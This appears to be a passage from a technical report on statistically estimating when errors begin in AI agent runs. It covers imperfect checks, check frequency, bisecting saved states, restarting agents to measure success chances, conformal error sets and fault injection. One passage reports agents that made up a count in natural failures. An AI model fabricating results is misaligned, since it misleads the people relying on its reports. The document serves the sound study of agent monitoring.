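If we know how often a check is wrong, we can account for its mistakes when estimating when an error began. Suppose each check misses an existing error 20% of the time, and a run passes at steps 10 and 20 but fails at step 30. With an onset rate of 3% per step, the chances that the error began in the first, second and third ten-step stretches are 26%, 19% and 14% before we consider the check results. An error from the second stretch must have been missed once, so we multiply its chance by 0.2. An error from the first must have been missed twice, so we multiply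 by 0.04.

Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities are about 5%, 20% and 74%. The recorded interval, (20, 30], is still the most likely one for the onset, but there is about a one in four chance that the onset falls outside it.

Deng, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses*, use this kind of sum to study Alzheimer's disease. Their method allows for missed cases and false alarms, and also models death, which can happen before diagnosis. For their data on 759 people, they assume that a diagnosis detects 83% of cases and correctly clears only 55% of people without the disease. They treat autopsy as a final check that is always right.

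One study used simulations to compare its new method with two simpler ones. One of these trusts the first positive diagnosis and places onset between it and the previous visit. The other uses only the last diagnosis or the autopsy, which shows whether the disease had begun by then. In one scenario, diagnoses detected 90% of cases and cleared 60% of healthy people, and half of those who died had an autopsy. The true effect of one risk factor on the disease was 0.50 on a logarithmic scale. The new method's estimates averaged 0.51, while trusting the first positive diagnosis gave 0.14 and using the last result gave 0.25.

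Both simpler methods also overestimated the risk of the disease, because false alarms were so common. Trusting the first positive diagnosis was especially misleading early on, since a healthy person could get one at any visit. The simulations therefore don't show the late onsets that false passes cause, but they do show that misdiagnosis can ruin an analysis and that a model can correct for it. Agents' tests can produce false alarms too, for example when a test fails at random or checks for something the task didn't require.

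Deng and colleagues assume that the disease never goes away, so their method can't estimate recovery. For errors that come and go, we can instead add the chances of a miss and a false alarm at each check to the panel model. This makes it a hidden Markov model, which the msm package can fit. A failure, a pass and another failure could be either one error with a false pass or two errors with a recovery between them, and the model weights each explanation by its probability.

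### What extra data can settle

To find out how often a check misses errors, someone has to examine work that passed. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 checks pass and 300 correctly fail, and a careful review of 100 randomly chosen passes finds errors in 10. That implies about 70 false passes, so the check missed about 70 of 370 errors, or 19%. Because the review was small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%, and it would be wise to repeat the analysis at both ends of that range.

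The audit in *SWE-Proof* doesn't give this number directly, because it measured the share of passes that were wrong, not the share of errors that the tests missed. To convert one into the other, we would also need to know how many wrong changes the tests rejected.

Analysts can estimate the surfacing rate and how often agents repair errors unprompted by scheduling checks whose results the agent never sees. With a record of what triggered each check, they can also model the prompted ones. Both are fairly easy to add to new runs. For old logs with neither, analysts have to assume how strongly hidden errors prompted the checks, then test how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

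Misses are harder to correct for when a test misses the same error every time. Rerunning the test won't reveal the error, but a different kind of test may, if it doesn't share the first one's blind spot. If an error never produces a message and passes every available check, estimating how often it occurs requires an assumption from outside the data. Without one, the estimated onset rate covers only the errors that someone could have found.

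## How can the interval be shortened and the estimates tested?

Every estimate so far depends on assumptions about what happened between a passed check and the step where an error surfaced. Those assumptions matter less when the interval is shorter, and the simplest way to shorten it is to check more often.

### How often to check

If agents repair errors at a rate of 25% per step, checks every 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps find 88%, 61%, 38% and 20% of errors, respectively. As checks become more frequent, their number rises much faster than the number of errors found. For example, if errors begin at 1% of steps, 100,000 steps contain 1,000 errors. Checking every 20 steps takes 5,000 checks and finds about 200 of these errors, while checking every 2 steps takes 50,000 checks and finds about 880.

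| Steps between checks | Checks needed | Errors found | Errors found per 1,000 added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 199 | 40 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 377 | 36 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 610 | 23 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 875 | 9 |

When checks go from every 20 steps to every 10, each added check helps almost as much as each of the first checks did. Each check added in going from every 5 steps to every 2 helps much less, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the time and tokens it takes. A check that runs as ordinary code takes microseconds, according to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), while asking a language model to judge takes seconds and uses tokens. A full test suite can take minutes. If it takes one minute, checking a 100-step run every 2 steps adds 50 minutes, and checking it every 10 steps adds 10.

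Quick checks often verify less. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that inspects each shell command before it runs. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. But it checks a command's syntax and options, so it would pass a valid command that moves an agent into the wrong folder. A sensible compromise is to run a quick check of one important property at every step and the full test suite every ten steps.

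Agents' own checks are too rare to rely on. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents built on seven models checked their work after only 7% to 17% of the turns in which they edited something. When reminded after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. But reminders and feedback from checks both change how the agent works. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), success on desktop tasks rose from 21.7% to 23.4% when a model reviewed the work at the end, and to 24.3% when it did so every five steps. This is another reason to hide check results from the agent when measuring how it recovers unaided.

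The best gap between checks depends on the recovery rate, which the analyst is trying to estimate. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) reviews work on this problem, including two-stage designs. For agents, checking a few runs at every step could give a rough recovery rate, which could then be used to set the gap for the remaining runs. Too wide a gap can make a flexible model's estimates unreliable. In one of Gomon and Putter's simulations, nobody was observed during periods of at least 2.8 years, and the estimates swung above and below the true values.

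### Testing saved states afterwards

An analyst can run checks after an error surfaces instead of while the agent is working. If a program saves the agent's files and settings after every step, the analyst can test only the saved states that would narrow the interval.

In the git run, the interval was (1, 23], and the test is whether the current folder belongs to a repository. Testing the state after step 12, the midpoint, would show that it does not, which narrows the interval to (1, 12]. Tests at steps 6, 3 and 2 would also fail and leave (1, 2], so the error began at step 2. This takes four tests, whereas checking every step between 1 and 23 would take 21. Because each test halves the interval, 100 candidate steps would need at most seven tests.

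This search, called bisection, always ends at a step where the state went from right to wrong. If the agent made and repaired an earlier error, the search might find that error instead of the one that surfaced. Testing a few more states between the step it finds and the step where the later error surfaced makes this mistake less likely.

### Re-running the agent

Bisection needs a test that works on unfinished tasks, but many tasks have none. Half-written code, for example, can fail its tests even when the agent has made no mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead restart the agent many times from saved states of a failed run. They then use the task's final tests to measure how often the agent still succeeds from each state. They call this probability the state's prefix value.

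In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from the state after step 5, but in none of 32 from the state after step 6. Something at step 6 removed nearly all of the agent's remaining chance of success.

Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps. They studied failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because a run has little chance of success to lose on a task the agent almost always fails. To rebuild a saved state, they repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the results with the log. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. Most of the other runs printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. The main analysis covers 47 failed runs.

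The search first restarts the agent eight times from each of a series of states, five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between neighbouring states, it restarts the agent from the state halfway between them, keeps the half with the larger fall, and repeats until the fall lies between two consecutive steps. It then increases the number of restarts on both sides of the largest fall to 32. The result is an interval (a, b], where the agent's chance of success is higher after step a than after step b.

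The procedure also looks for a point of no return, the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success is below 15%, with 95% confidence. Each run took 331 restarts on average, including 55 used only to test labels.

The search narrowed the largest drop to a single step in 34 of the 47 runs, but both ends of the interval had at least 32 restarts in only 13. In the other runs, the drop that had looked largest shrank when the researchers added restarts, and another drop that had been smaller and had fewer restarts became the largest. We should expect this because chance has probably exaggerated the largest of several noisy differences.

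Shen and colleagues tested how repeatable the result is by simulating new restarts from their fitted curves and searching again. The search found the step with the curve's largest drop in 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%. The interval (a, b] is therefore an estimate that may well be wrong, unlike an interval between a reliable pass and a reliable failure. Starting from more widely spaced states reduced the number of restarts, not counting the label tests, from 276 to 230 and was just as accurate. Omitting the extra restarts at the end reduced the number to 147, but the search then found the right step only 16% of the time.

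### Labels and drops in success

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs, using the instructions from Rahman and colleagues. The models found no mistake in 26 of their 188 answers, and only 7 answers fell in the interval with the largest drop. The researchers then restarted the agent at least 16 times on each side of 95 labelled steps and measured no drop at 64 of them. A human annotator who labelled 30 of the runs did little better than the models, with 2 of 23 labels in the interval with the largest drop.

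Some of these steps may still have lowered the agent's chance of success. With 16 restarts on each side, a true fall from 40% to 30% would look like no fall about a third of the time. Most labelled steps probably didn't cause a large drop, though, since the measured drop reached 0.2 at only 4 of the 95. Also, 43 of the 162 labels came after the point of no return, when the agent's chance of success was already too low to fall much further.

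A first mistake and a drop in the chance of success are different definitions of onset, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong. Annotators mark a mistake whether or not the agent would have repaired it, but the chance of success barely changes after a mistake that the agent almost always repairs. The chance can also fall at a step that looks harmless. In the run with the sharp drop at step 6, the agent had just confirmed a bug in how a plotting library spaces its figures. At step 6 it ran an ordinary file search, but in the wrong part of the code. Three of the four models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full.

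The difference between the two definitions matters for estimating recovery. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success while on track and repairs five in six of its errors, as in the three-state example. An error then lowers its chance of success only to about 50%. We would need about 200 restarts on each side, not 32, for a drop of that size to be twice its standard error. A search for large drops will therefore mostly find errors that agents seldom repair, and a recovery rate estimated from those errors would be far too low.

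The chance of success also depends on how many steps the agent has left. For ten runs, Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage with the full 100 steps available from every saved state. The largest drop moved later in four runs, and in two it moved to the end. A drop late in a run may therefore mean only that the agent was running out of steps.

The success curve is a better guide than the models' labels for deciding when to restart an agent. Shen and colleagues started 240 fresh runs at the points where their curves favoured a restart, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agents had continued. They calculated that restarting at the points the models labelled would reduce the success rate, partly because the models also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed.

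### Failures without a single onset

In 17 of the 47 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the agent lost its chance of success more gradually. In one of these, the agent succeeded in 6 of 8 restarts from step 5 and reached the point of no return at step 28, but the largest single drop made up only a fifth of the loss. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a weaker agent, and 40 of its 60 failures were gradual. The failed runs in which Rahman and colleagues could not identify a first mistake may also have been gradual.

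Gradual failures don't fit a model in which a run is either on track or in error. For these runs, it would be safer to record an interval that covers the whole decline, (5, 28] in the example above, than to pick the step with the largest drop, which would be a nearly arbitrary onset. The interval keeps the run in the data and shows how little we know about when it went wrong.

Another option is to estimate when runs pass the point of no return instead of when errors begin. This point exists for both sudden and gradual failures, and the researchers could identify it in all 47 runs. However, it depends on the 15% threshold and doesn't cover errors that the agent repaired. In two runs, it came before the first step because the agent's chance of success on those tasks was already too low.

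### Sets that contain the labelled error

Re-running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, and impossible if the agent has sent emails or changed a live database that nobody can restore. A cheaper option uses runs that people have already labelled. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* describes how to turn a language model's predictions into a set of consecutive steps that contains the labelled decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

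In the version that works best for early errors, we ask a model to score how suspicious each step looks. We divide each score by the length of the run, add up the results from the first step, and keep every step until the total passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, we calculate the total up to the labelled error in each of n other runs and sort these totals from smallest to largest. For 80% coverage, we use the total at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.

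With 92 labelled runs, the threshold is the 75th smallest total. If a new run is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its total up to the error is equally likely to take any of the 93 positions in the combined ranking. The set contains the error when that total is among the 75 smallest, which has a probability of 75/93, or 80.6%.

This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are useless, but poor scores tend to produce large sets. On the runs in Who&When, the best method that keeps consecutive steps removed only 31% of a run on average, at a target of 80%, so a typical set for a 50-step run would contain about 35 steps. The most that any method of this kind removed on average was 80% of a run, on maths problems into which the researchers had injected errors, mostly early in the run.

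The sets on Who&When are even less useful for onset intervals than their size suggests. The best method's sets always start at step 1, so they can make the right end of an interval earlier but can't move the left end. Another version, which removes steps from both ends, removed only 19% to 22% of each run.

Putting such a set directly into the likelihood as (L, R] would also be a mistake, because the term F(R) − F(L) assumes that the onset is certainly in the interval, and an 80% set misses the labelled error in one run out of five. The 80% is also an average over all runs. If half the runs are short and the sets contain the error in 95% of those, they could contain it in only 65% of the long ones.

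The guarantee also applies to the labelled onset, which may not be the true one. If annotators tend to mark errors too late, the sets will be too late as well. The method assumes that each failed run has one decisive error and that new runs resemble the labelled ones. The second assumption may stop being true when a team changes its model or tasks.

The likelihood assumes that the two endpoints give no information about the onset except that it lies between them. But the threshold already depends on where errors occurred in the labelled runs, so treating the sets as new data would partly count the same information twice. It is better to use the sets to decide which saved states to test first. The results can then determine L and R.

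Some statistical methods give a guarantee about the true time of a change instead of a label. In *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) start with an alarm from a program that watches a stream of data, such as a monitor's score at each step of a run, and then test every earlier step as the possible start of the change.

If the change began at step 10, the scores from step 10 onwards should look as if they came in random order. If it began later, normal scores would come first and abnormal ones after, so the order would not look random. A similar test on the preceding scores rules out steps that are too late. The set of steps that pass both tests includes the true start with at least the chosen probability, provided the alarm came after the change. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) does the same for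 complete records.

However, the method requires that the order of the scores before the change not matter, nor the order of those after it. Agents usually read files, then edit them, then run tests, so a monitor's scores may shift even when nothing is wrong. The method could then mistake the first edit for the start of an error. It would work for agents only with a score that stays stable during normal work.

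### Injecting errors at known steps

To test an estimator, we need runs in which we know when the errors began. One way to get such runs is to inject errors deliberately. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes replacing a correct tool output with a plausible but wrong one. The program in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) records the type and location of every injected fault in a separate file.

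Injected faults can be silent. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) insert faults into data systems for agents to diagnose. In one case, the system uses the previous day's exchange rates, so a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no error message appears.

To test these methods, we could inject 1,000 errors at random steps, check the runs every ten steps, and give the estimator only the results of the checks. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing each error at each step, about 377 of them should still be present at the next check. A good estimator should produce an estimate of about 1,000 from those results. Since the agent will also make errors of its own, we would need some runs without injected errors to measure how many.

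The test should also keep the runs that succeed. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* kept only the runs that failed after an injection, which suited the search for decisive errors but would bias a recovery rate. Repeating the test with most errors early in the run would also be wise, because spreading them evenly favours any estimator that assumes an even spread.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows how quickly some injected errors can be detected. The study covers 2,823 runs, many with faults injected at known steps. One check tests whether a tool's output has a form that the tool could have produced. It flagged 218 of the faulty runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault, and none of 1,825 healthy runs. But it caught only 46% of the faults that corrupted the information given to the agent. The short delay therefore applies only to faults that this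 check can detect, and a wrong number in the right format could stay hidden much longer.

Natural failures looked different from injected ones. In 30 runs without injected faults, Dubey found 11 failures. In seven, the agent stopped without finishing, and in three it made up a count. Monitors calibrated on healthy runs caught one of the three made-up counts and ranked the failures no better than chance. Eleven failures are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that detection delays for injected faults may not predict those for natural errors.

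Injected errors may have different effects from natural ones, even when they look alike. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on multiplication problems with injected mistakes did not teach them to correct their own errors, although the injected mistakes included 95% to 99% of those the models made themselves. This result concerns training, not how agents recover during a task. Still, an agent's own error usually follows from its earlier reasoning, which may make it harder for the agent to notice than a fault from outside. Injection can show whether an estimator works on runs with injected errors, but the recovery rate measured on those runs may not apply to natural errors.

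### Hiding labels from natural runs

Another test would use natural errors. We could take runs in which annotators labeled the state at every step, hide all but every k-th label, and fit a panel model to the remaining labels. We would then compare the estimated rates with those from the full labels. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with agent logs.

Duan and colleagues' data would be a good starting point because it shows where each natural error began and, for most repaired errors, where it ended. We could count a run as in error while any of its marked errors remains open. Rahman and colleagues' labels are less suitable because they don't show whether the run was still in error.

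Sensible gaps to try are 2, 5 and 10 steps. With a gap of 5, there are five ways to choose which labels to keep, and we should use each in turn. To measure the uncertainty, we could repeatedly resample whole tasks, because different runs of the same task are likely to have similar errors.

If recovery happens at a constant rate, the panel model's estimate should stay about the same as the gap between checks grows, while an estimate based on midpoints should fall. In these data, the panel estimate might fall too, since the recovery times don't fit a constant rate. If so, it would then make sense to try a model with two kinds of error, one that agents repair quickly and one that they rarely repair. The widest gap would be a demanding test, because at a constant rate that matches the median recovery time of two steps on desktop tasks, checks every ten steps would find only about a third of the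 errors.

The labels we keep would act as evenly spaced checks that are always right, so the basic test covers only the effect of the gaps between checks. We could make the test more realistic by changing a fifth of the "in error" labels to "on track", which imitates false passes, or by keeping more labels just after an error begins, which imitates checks prompted by trouble. Models that correct for these problems should then give rates close to those from the full labels.

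Testing only on simulated runs can be misleading, even though they are easy to produce and their true rates are known. On simulated curves with one large drop, Shen and colleagues' search came within one step of the right answer 94% of the time. When they simulated from curves fitted to real runs, which often had several small drops, it did so only 36% of the time.

Hiding labels avoids that problem because the errors are real, but it only compares the estimates with the annotators' judgement. Any error the annotators missed will be absent from both the full labels and the reduced set, so the test can't show whether a model accounts for such errors. Tests with injected faults can show this, because we know how many faults there were.
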